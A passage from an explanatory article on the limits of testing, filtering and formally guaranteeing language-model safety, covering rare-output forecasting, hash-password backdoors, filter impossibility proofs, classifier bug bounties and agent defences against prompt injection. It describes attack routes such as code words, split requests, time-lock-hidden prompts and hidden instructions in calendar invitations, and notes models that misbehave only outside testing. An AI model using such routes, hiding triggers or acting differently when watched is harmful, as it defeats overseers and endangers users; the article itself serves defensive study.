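The largest figures are uncertain because nobody checked them by sampling millions of replies. Ordinary sampling was enough to check the riskiest rewordings, and it confirmed that they produced harmful replies much sooner. So an attacker who varies the wording needs far less effort than one who repeats the same request, and a tester who uses only one wording can miss nearly all of the risk.

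These are small open models without filters or account bans, and writing prejudiced text takes no expertise. The numbers therefore don't measure how much work it would take to get dangerous technical knowledge out of a well-guarded commercial product.

An attacker with a fixed budget also has to choose between many cheap attempts and fewer good ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) simulated this choice by generating attack prompts with two Claude models, one 10 to 100 times as expensive as the other. Forecasts from a few hundred prompts identified the better model in 63% of cases, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. The forecasts were right in 79% of cases where the two differed by a factor of more than 100. In one example, it was better to buy ten times as many prompts from the weaker model.

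### Forecasting the worst prompt

Most of the risk in a large deployment can come from a few prompts that are unusually effective at producing unwanted behaviour, which a small test is likely to miss. Jones and colleagues estimate how effective these will be from the most effective prompts in the test. For each test prompt, they measure the probability *p* of the unwanted behaviour and compute −log(−log p). They plot the ten highest values against the logarithm of how rare such a prompt is, fit a straight line, and extend it to rarer prompts.

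In the following made-up example, the line has a slope that halves −log p each time the number of prompts grows tenfold:

| Prompts | −log p of the worst prompt | Probability of bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13.5% |

A tester who tried 1,000 prompts and sampled one reply to each would almost certainly see nothing wrong. But the forecast is that 100,000 prompts would include one that works about one time in seven.

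Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare events such as record floods, gives some reason to expect a straight line. To test this, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when 900 prompts were used to forecast the worst of 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed badly. The forecasts were too low about a third of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts.

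In most of these tests, the "behaviour" was one fixed sentence of instructions, whose probability can be computed in a single run of the model. In practice, a model could word the same instructions in many ways. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test that sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted a reply as harmful if it contained a key term. In that test, the forecast correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst prompt would produce a harmful reply more than half the time.

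The longest forecasts covered a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts. Going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion would be a millionfold increase, and nobody has checked that the line stays straight that far. The method also assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who change their approach after failed attempts.

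### Estimating outputs that never appeared in the test

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for a harder task, estimating how often random prompts make a model choose a particular token under greedy decoding when the probability is between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They used models with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random prompt, such as strings of Spanish tokens. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion prompts of each kind. The estimation methods were limited to 65,536 runs, too few for plain sampling, which would usually not produce the token even once.

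One approach to estimating how likely a model is to produce a given token is to search for prompts that produce it and correct for how unusual those prompts are. The other approach splits each of the model's final vectors into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 real vectors give about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of artificial vectors that would produce the token. It can be wrong because the two parts may not be independent. For example, pairing heights and weights at random would overestimate how many people are both very tall and very light.

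Wu and Hilton found that both approaches beat plain sampling and that searching was the better of the two. However, the search often found no suitable prompt and gave an estimate of zero, which their error measure could not handle. They therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester in practice wouldn't know.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison with an error measure that allows estimates of zero. The search methods frequently returned zero for the rarest tokens, and recombining vectors overestimated the probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens. The paper's own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones, so a one-in-a-billion event can become nine steps that each have a probability of one in ten. The method creates artificial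 internal vectors, keeps those closest to producing the token, varies them and repeats. Its estimates were the most accurate on average but more scattered.

The best method depends on which mistakes matter most. If an underestimate is much worse than an overestimate, as it may be for a catastrophic failure, the recombination method is best because it errs on the high side. Wrongly estimating zero is the worst mistake for a safety test, because the result looks the same as one for a safe model.

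These methods work on outputs far too rare for sampling to detect, but only for single tokens in tiny models. Wu and Hilton point out that a company could easily filter out one forbidden token, and that the real concerns are long outputs and actions.

### A guarantee for classes of output

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) offers a guarantee that works for any model, however large, and needs no access to its weights. The tester first sorts all possible outputs into *N* classes, such as "safe" and "unsafe", and chooses a source of random prompts. The tester then tries to take enough samples to see every class with probability at least *p*, with a chance of at most δ of missing one.

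1. A class with probability *p* or more stays unseen in *m* samples with a probability of at most (1 − p)ᵐ.
2. There are at most *N* such classes, so the probability of missing any of them is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ.
3. This is no more than δ if *m* is at least log(δ/N) / log(1 − p).

The theorem also requires at least *N* samples. With two classes, δ = 0.05 and *p* at one in a million, log(0.025) is −3.69 and log(1 − *p*) is about −0.000001, so the tester needs about 3.7 million samples. With a thousand classes, the tester needs only about 9.9 million. But if every text of 100 tokens were its own class, the tester would need at least as many samples as there are such texts, which is as infeasible as listing them all.

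If no unsafe output appears in 3.7 million samples, the tester can be 95% confident that unsafe outputs have a probability below one in a million for these prompts. Cheng and colleagues at one point call a class that does not appear "unreachable" with this confidence. That is too strong, because the class may still be possible with a probability below the threshold being tested.

They also ask whether users can get every class of output no matter how a conversation begins. To find out, they sample many openings and keep only the classes seen after every one. In the main experiment, they asked three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters for stories with a given formality between 0 and 1. Another program scored each story, and the model then had four more turns to correct itself, with feedback on whether its story was too formal or informal.

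Without examples in the prompt, none of the models covered the whole scale within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered it from at least 90% of openings, but SmolLM3-3B did not. The models often overcorrected after feedback. Larger Qwen models did better, but without examples even the 14-billion-parameter model missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for choosing levels at random.

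Before the experiment, Cheng and colleagues checked by hand that some prompt could produce the requested levels, including both ends of the scale. So the models could produce the levels missing from the results, but the prompts in the test didn't elicit them.

The guarantee therefore offers little protection against attackers. It holds for the chosen source of prompts, and Cheng and colleagues state that it doesn't transfer to another. If the tester picks tokens at random, the probability of drawing one particular string of 10 tokens is about 10⁻⁴⁷, so the model can pass the test even if that string works as an attack every time. An attacker who knows the string will use it on the first attempt. A tester can include known attacks among the prompts, but the guarantee still won't cover attacks invented later.

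### Triggers that no test can find

A prompt that produces a given output can exist and still be impossible to find in practice. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with a model that returns the SHA-256 hash of its prompt. A hash function quickly turns any text into a string of fixed length, in this case 256 bits. Some prompt almost certainly produces any particular hash, but there is no publicly known practical way to find it. The probability of each hash is still easy to estimate at about one in 10⁷⁷, because the hashes behave as if they were random.

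Someone who builds or supplies a model could use the same property to hide a trigger. The model would compute the hash of part of each prompt and compare it with the hash of a secret password, stored in its weights. If they matched, the model would follow harmful instructions, and otherwise it would behave normally. Only the person who chose the password could set it off. Testing almost certainly wouldn't reveal the behaviour, because the chance of guessing a long random password is practically zero. Someone who examined the weights might find the hash check, but they still couldn't work out the password.

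Even a perfect estimate of how often random prompts cause harm would then be misleading. The estimate would be roughly one in 10⁷⁷, which looks safe, but the person with the password can cause harm every time.

This argument shows that no amount of testing can prove that a model from an untrusted supplier is safe. But it is about deliberate sabotage, and it gives no reason to think that ordinary training creates such locks. Simple rewording easily defeats refusals, which suggests that most weaknesses are much easier to find.

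Wu and Hilton are also concerned about a model that looks for signs of whether it is being tested and misbehaves only in real use. They suggest using random prompts varied enough to give every real situation at least a tiny probability, and estimating how often the model would do something catastrophic. The definition of catastrophe would have to exclude anything the model could do by accident, since random prompts would otherwise cause many false alarms. Methods that search for bad prompts would fail if the signs of real use were hard to imitate. This is one reason Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods that use the model's internal vectors, even though these did worse in their experiments.

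### Patterns in a model's predictions

Language models are more orderly than hash functions, which have no pattern that lets someone predict their results from other results. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) studied large tables with a row for each prompt and columns for possible continuations. The entries are the logits the model gives to the next token after a prompt and a continuation.

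Every row of a low-rank table is a weighted sum of a few basic rows. Suppose the row for prompt A is 2, 0, 1 and the row for prompt B is 0, 1, 3. Someone who knows that the row for prompt C is the sum of these two can work out that it is 2, 1, 4 without running the model on C.

Golowich and colleagues built tables with up to 10,000 prompts and 10,000 continuations from a range of open models. A fairly small number of basic rows reproduced each table approximately. The number needed for a given accuracy depends on how quickly the contributions of further basic rows shrink. If the *i*-th contribution shrinks like 1/iᵃ with *a* above 0.5, a fixed number of rows is enough for a table of any size, but if *a* is below 0.5, the number has to grow in proportion to the table. The value of *a* was 0.536 for the trained model OLMo-7b and 0.374 for a smaller OLMo model before any training.

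The value stayed about the same for smaller and larger tables, so Golowich and colleagues expect it to hold for all prompts. But the value is not far above the threshold, and 10,000 prompts are a tiny fraction of the total.

They used the pattern to continue a prompt by running the model only on other prompts. For each of 50 pieces of Wikipedia text, they found a weighted sum of other prompts that matched it. They then ran the model on those prompts, added up the logits with the same weights, picked a token and attached it to every prompt. They repeated this until they had 15 tokens. The results were closer to the model's own predictions than those of a version from partway through its training. This held even when the other prompts were nonsense made of shuffled tokens, although the match was less close.

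Golowich and colleagues suggest that attackers could use this to get around filters that check prompts, since each prompt would look like nonsense, but they did not test it. An attacker would need a service that reveals its logits. To find the weights in the experiment, the researchers had to run the model on the original text with other continuations, though they think a different model could supply the weights. The growing answer also appears at the end of every prompt, so a filter might still recognise it.

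*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) proves that if a model's tables are close enough to low rank, an efficient algorithm can build a good copy of the whole model by querying its logits. A simplified version of the algorithm copied a small story-writing model, and the copy wrote readable but clumsy sentences.

The theorem assumes that the error falls much faster than it does in real models as the number of basic rows, *d*, grows. The assumed error is 1/dᶜ for some large constant *c*, but in OLMo2-1b the error fell roughly as 1/d⁰·¹, so halving it takes about 1,000 times as many rows.

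Even a copy that met the theorem's conditions would not help much with rare outputs. The theorem limits the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of outputs. If this distance is 1%, the original could produce harmful text in up to 1% of cases while the copy never does. The two models are also close only on average over text that the original would typically write, and attackers often use very untypical text. Low rank therefore makes ordinary behaviour more predictable, but it does not limit what an unusual prompt can make the model produce.

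### How far formal proofs reach

A formal proof of safety would have to cover every prompt, including those no tester would think of. So far, the only outputs proven unreachable for trained language models are single tokens that can never get the highest score.

Researchers have made some progress on calculating probabilities without sampling. Parulekar and Liu describe a 2026 method that tracks the distribution of values through a network layer by layer and can outperform sampling, including for rare events. The method applies to wide MLPs with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Trained language models have neither, and they also contain attention layers.

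A proof also needs an exact definition of the output it rules out. This is easy for a token but hard for something like "dangerous advice". Wu and Hilton suggest defining buggy code, for example, as code for which GPT-4 outputs "yes" when asked whether it contains bugs. That is precise enough for mathematics, but a proof would then have to cover GPT-4's behaviour as well, and the definition would misclassify code wherever GPT-4 does.

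Hidden triggers also limit what any general method can do. If a program could quickly tell, for every model, whether any prompt that begins with given text sets off a given behaviour, someone could use it to recover a trigger password that a model stores only as a hash. They would recover it one token at a time, by testing each possible next token and keeping one that works. So as long as hash functions are hard to reverse, no program can do this quickly for every model. Proofs about a particular model are still possible, especially if its developers designed it to be easy to analyse.

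## What protections outside the model can guarantee

Nobody can test every prompt or prove what a large model will never write. Many security specialists therefore assume it could write anything, and try to make the system around it safe even if it does.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues for this approach. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this because a database can keep commands and data apart. A language model can't, because its operator's instructions and a stranger's email both reach it as tokens, and it predicts the next token from all of them.

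David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a helper that outsiders can always trick into misusing its privileges. Designers should rely on ordinary code to limit what the system can do, and assume that an attacker may get direct access to every tool the model can use. If an organisation can't accept the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model.

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current models, but they think a well-designed system can stay secure even if its model is vulnerable.

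How much a protection outside the model can guarantee depends on what it has to check. A filter that classifies text as harmful can make mistakes, whereas a program that compares an email address with a list doesn't have to interpret what a text means.

### Why no filter can judge every output

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, give three arguments against relying on filters that judge meaning.

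The first concerns programs. Rice's theorem implies that no method can correctly tell for every program whether it behaves in some forbidden way. A filter therefore can't correctly sort all the code a model might write into malware and harmless software. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the theorem strictly applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory, but point out that virus detection is hard on real ones too. A filter could still be safe if it blocked every program it couldn't show to be harmless, but it would then block a lot of useful code.

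Their second argument covers texts of limited length. Suppose a filter allows some texts and blocks others. A user and a model could agree on a code that replaces each of several blocked texts with an allowed one. The model writes the allowed text, and the user decodes it. Any allowed text could stand for a blocked one under some code, so a filter that checks only the output and has to stop coded messages must block either everything or nothing.

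But the model has to learn the code, usually from the prompt. A filter that reads the prompt and the output together may detect it, and Glukhov and colleagues say that their proof doesn't cover such filters. The user could, however, describe the code as a computer program, which brings back the first problem. The model also has to apply the code without mistakes, which was harder in 2023 than it is now.

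The third argument is that harmless outputs can be combined into something harmful. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, consists of functions that each have ordinary uses. An attacker can request these functions in separate conversations and put them together. Even a filter that classified every individual reply correctly would let all of them through.

Limiting each reply does not limit what someone can learn from many replies, even if the model can only answer "yes" or "no". A user could ask it to compose a forbidden text, convert it to bits and reveal one bit per conversation. A page of 3,000 characters, at 8 bits each, would take 24,000 conversations. This would be hard in practice, because a provider could easily notice so many similar requests, and the bits won't fit together if the model words the text differently each time.

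Glukhov and colleagues add that the attacker must know how to combine the pieces. A model that provides the letters of the alphabet reveals nothing, because anyone who can arrange them into the forbidden text already knows that text.

### Prompts that no fast filter can recognise

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can pick out the harmful prompts. The proof hides a harmful request inside an innocent-looking prompt:

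1. The attacker encrypts the request. The key is the solution to a time-lock puzzle, which the attacker can create quickly but others need a long time to solve.
2. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits. The attacker has a small language model write an innocent prompt, but uses these bits for its random choices of tokens.
3. The filter sees a prompt that looks like any other from the small model. It doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't tell that the prompt hides anything.
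4. The large model works out which random bits would have led to this prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

The puzzle relies on repeated squaring. A small example starts with 2 and squares it ten times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by 33. The results are 4, 16, 25, 31, 4, 16, 25, 31, 4 and 16, so the solution is 16. Someone who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 can take a shortcut. Squaring ten times means raising 2 to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024. They can replace 1,024 with 4, its remainder after division by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, and compute 2⁴ = 16. With very large primes and a huge number of squarings, the shortcut is still fast, but the proof relies on the assumption that anyone who doesn't know the primes has to do the squarings one after another.

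The theorem shows only that such models exist. Ball and colleagues build one by adding the decoding steps to an ordinary model, and they accept that its behaviour may be contrived. The proof gives no reason to think that ordinary training produces a model that searches its prompts for hidden puzzles, so it doesn't show that any model in use is impossible to filter. Ball and colleagues reply that weaknesses that once looked artificial have led to real attacks, such as the theft of over $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016. The result matters most for a model from an untrusted supplier, who could add the decoding steps just as they could add a secret password.

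A filter on the output might still stop this attack, because the model writes its harmful answer openly. Ball and colleagues therefore prove separately that for any model, there is another that produces harmful outputs that no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's, even a filter that runs for longer than the model.

The proof defines "harmful" in an unusual way, by the judgment of a hypothetical judge who can solve puzzles that no efficient program can solve. A reader without the key couldn't extract the hidden content either, so the theorem has little bearing on readable instructions for a weapon. It fits better with harm that appears only when someone acts on the output. Ball and colleagues give the example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients.

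A new attack on one kind of cryptography would remove some versions of these results but not all of them. The squaring puzzle fails if someone can quickly find the prime factors, which a large enough quantum computer could do. Other time-lock puzzles depend on a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) and may resist quantum computers. If the attacker and the model share a secret key, the proof needs only one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and it also covers slower filters. If they use a random key as long as the message to hide a single request, the proof needs no unproven assumption.

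Ball and colleagues conclude that filters with no access to a model's internal workings can't make it safe. Their conclusion doesn't rule out filters that read the model's internal vectors, and some companies now use such filters.

### How well filters work in practice

A filter that someone can break in theory may still require more resources to break than most people have. The most detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic, which has a stake in the results.

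Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, wrote a list of allowed and forbidden subjects and had a language model generate examples of both. They translated and reworded these examples, added known jailbreak techniques and trained two classifiers on the result. One classifier checks the prompt, and the other checks the reply as the model writes it and can stop the reply at any token.

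The company offered up to $15,000 to people who could break an early version. Over an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts, none of the 405 people it invited got answers to all ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model gives. But this version also refused many harmless requests. A later version blocked over 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It refused an additional 0.38% of real traffic and required 23.7% more computation. Anthropic has since reported that participants in a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most forbidden questions in a field.

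*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got past the early design, both of which resemble the arguments of Glukhov and colleagues. In one, the attacker scatters pieces of a forbidden question through a harmless text and has the model reassemble it. In the other, the model uses code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals, so that its reply looks harmless to a filter that checks it without the prompt. These attacks can also make the model less capable. With two of them, Claude Opus 4's score on a test of advanced science fell from 74% to 32% and 49%. The gap between the two lower scores suggests that attackers could find versions that weaken the model less.

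Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the two classifiers with one that evaluates the prompt and reply together. To save compute, they added a lighter first check that passes only suspicious exchanges to this classifier. In the final version, the first check is a probe, a simple formula applied to the internal vectors that the model computes anyway. They paid people to attack each version and counted an attack as high-risk if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

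| System | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Computing cost of the filter (first row = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Cost clearly fell, but the gain in security is less certain because the counts are so small. If the final system were no better than the first, we would expect about 3.7 high-risk attacks in 198,000 attempts, with a 12% chance of seeing one or none. The attackers found no universal jailbreak in about 1,700 hours on the final system, roughly a working year for one person, but a government could spend far more time. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, though they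 needed substantial effort and automated tools.

Filters also have to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and strict filters can make a model less useful. Claude Fable 5 is very good at hacking, so in 2026 Anthropic set its filters to block many requests that were probably harmless. According to Anthropic, the model launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that even asking "What is protein?" switched the user to a weaker model.

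Researchers at Amazon still found a way past the filters within days. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until July 1.

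In Anthropic's own tests, weaker models could find the same flaws and write the same exploit, so the bypass gave attackers little they didn't already have. A new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic writes that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is "probably impossible".

The filters have become less intrusive since then. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than Fable 5.1. The company considers the new safeguards as robust as the old ones.

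Providers also look for misuse after the model has replied. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Claude assesses each conversation right after replying. With Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the most serious ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, then in a million conversations the method would flag about 78 of the 100 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. Reviewers would therefore depend heavily on the priority score it also gives.

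Such a check can't take back an answer, but it can reveal a pattern. According to Help Net Security, the safeguards for the newest models also look across several requests. This partly defends against people who collect harmless pieces, unless they spread their requests over many accounts.

### Restricting the format of the output

A designer who can specify the form of every valid output in advance can guarantee that the model's output keeps to that form. At each step, a program works out which tokens could continue a valid output and sets the probability of all others to zero. This works like top-k sampling, except that a fixed grammar decides which tokens stay.

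Suppose a company uses a model to sort customer emails into "refund", "repair" and "other". If the program allows only these three outputs, no prompt can make it return anything else, even if the model assigns all three extremely low probabilities. But a customer can still hide an instruction in an email to make the model choose "refund". The guarantee also doesn't cover free text, so if the output format includes an unrestricted comment field, any text can appear there.

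Glukhov and colleagues describe the strictest version, in which the provider approves every possible input and output in advance. The model then works like a large lookup table. The provider could in principle check every combination of outputs a user might collect, but there may be far too many to check. Such a model would also be much less useful.

### Limiting what an agent can do

Ordinary code can check each of an agent's tool calls, such as a command to send an email, before it runs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe several ways to achieve this, all of which make the agent less flexible:

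- The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. A customer service bot might only be able to send a link to an order or to a settings page.
- The model writes a plan before it reads any untrusted text, and the system runs only the steps in the plan.
- A separate copy of the model, without tools, reads each document and may answer only yes or no. A malicious invoice can then get itself filed wrongly, but it can't tell the agent to send other files.
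- The system deletes the user's request once the model has turned it into a database query. A customer who slips in an order to offer a huge discount on a car can't influence the final quote that way.

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, combines a fixed plan with labels on data. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that one model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which has no tools, extracts values such as a date or an address from the untrusted text. The first model never receives these values. Each value carries a label that records where it came from and who may read it, and ordinary code checks the labels before any tool runs.

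In tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents that use tools, CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injections while the agent completed tasks about as well as it did without CaMeL, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). But *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that tests of such defences have focused on attacks that try to trigger actions the user didn't intend, which a fixed plan makes impossible by design. The tests are therefore weaker evidence about attacks that corrupt the data the plan uses without changing the plan itself.

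### An email agent with three permitted addresses

Suppose an agent may email only its user's boss, assistant and accountant. A few lines of code check the recipient before each email is sent and block any email to another address. The user asks the agent to send today's schedule to the boss. An outsider has sent a calendar invitation with hidden instructions.

No prompt can make the agent email the outsider, because the check doesn't depend on what the model writes. This holds only if the agent can't edit the list and has no other way to send data out. If it can open web pages, for example, it could put private information into a web address on the attacker's site.

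The agent can still send the wrong content to the three permitted people. A fixed plan and labels on data reduce this risk:

| What the hidden instructions try to do | Address list only | With a fixed plan | With a fixed plan and labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email private files to the outsider | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Email private files to the accountant | Possible | Blocked | Blocked |
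| Add a false meeting to the boss's email | Possible | Possible | Depends on the policy |

The plan is to read today's calendar and email the result to the boss. The hidden instructions can't change the recipient or add a step that opens private files, but they can change the text of the schedule.

Labels can stop this too, if the policy allows only trusted text in the body of an email. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives such policies a mathematical basis. In its model of an agent, changing untrusted data can't affect any value labelled trusted, so requiring a trusted subject and body guarantees that no outsider has influenced either. But every invitation from outside the company is untrusted, including the honest ones, so the agent would refuse to send any schedule that contains one. The user would then have to loosen the policy or approve the email by hand, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues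 warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions.

David C recommends a simpler rule from an online discussion between two programmers: when a model processes text from someone, it should have only that person's privileges. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do no more than the stranger could. It would be safe from most hidden instructions, but it couldn't check the user's private calendar to answer the stranger's question about a meeting.

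### Where the guarantees for agents stop

A plan can contain choices that depend on untrusted data. If the user says "pay the invoice if it is due, otherwise file it", whoever writes the invoice can influence which happens. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, calls this branch steering and accepts that its system allows it. The attacker can't add a third action but can pick the more harmful of the two.

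Some tasks don't allow a fixed plan, because the untrusted text contains the steps. An agent told to "do what my landlord's email asks" can't plan the task until it reads the email. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* adds that labels are hard to use with agents that operate a screen. A policy can restrict who may receive an email, but the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen.

The code that enforces the rules can also have flaws. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* discusses one in CaMeL's handling of labels. Suppose a program sets a variable to 0, then changes it to 1 if an untrusted email contains a certain word. If the word is missing, the variable stays at 0 and keeps its "trusted" label, even though the 0 reveals that the word is missing and the email's writer determined that value. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that a program's running time can also leak confidential data, and calls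 for a machine-checked proof that secrets can't reach public outputs except through approved channels.

Programmers can fix such flaws one by one, and the fixes hold whatever the model writes, but updating a filter to block one wording leaves attackers countless others to try.

None of this prevents a chatbot from explaining something dangerous, since there is no action for the code to block. To stop such an explanation, the provider has to judge what the text means or allow only answers it has approved in advance.

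### What changes with access to the model

All these protections need someone to run them. If users can only send text to a company's servers, the company controls the filters, the decoding rules and the tools. It can keep logs, limit the number of requests and close accounts. It can also limit some abilities to users it has vetted. Help Net Security reports that organisations must apply for access to Mythos 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2 but has looser safeguards for cybersecurity and biology.

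The company loses some of this control if it also reveals the probabilities of possible next tokens. Users can choose a token that the company's decoding rule would have removed and add it to the text themselves. They can also measure whether a small change to a prompt makes a forbidden answer more likely, which gives them much more guidance than a refusal. They may be able to infer a prompt's continuation from the answers to other prompts, because the model's logits follow a low-rank pattern. A filter can still check each request, but it may never see the finished text.

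People can use a model's text output alone to train another model to imitate it, and the copy lacks the original's filters. Help Net Security reports that, according to Anthropic, this happens on an industrial scale. Anthropic has previously found that the techniques it uses in Fable 5.2 reduced the amount of data copiers collect by 90% to 99%, which slows copying but doesn't rule it out.

With open weights, whoever runs the model decides whether any outside protection applies. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but users can leave it out. They can also remove limits on decoding, give the model any tools they have and make as many attempts as their computing resources allow, without anyone else seeing a log.

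Outside protections are still useful for open models. A company that runs an open model as its email agent can restrict it to the same three addresses, and a stranger who sends it a malicious invitation can't turn the restriction off. The company can, however, so the restriction doesn't protect outsiders from whoever runs the model.

Protections on the victim's side still work against a criminal who runs an open model. A bank that requires a second confirmation for every transfer doesn't need to know which model, if any, wrote the payment request. To keep an open model from providing dangerous knowledge, the developer has to act before release, for example by filtering the training data.
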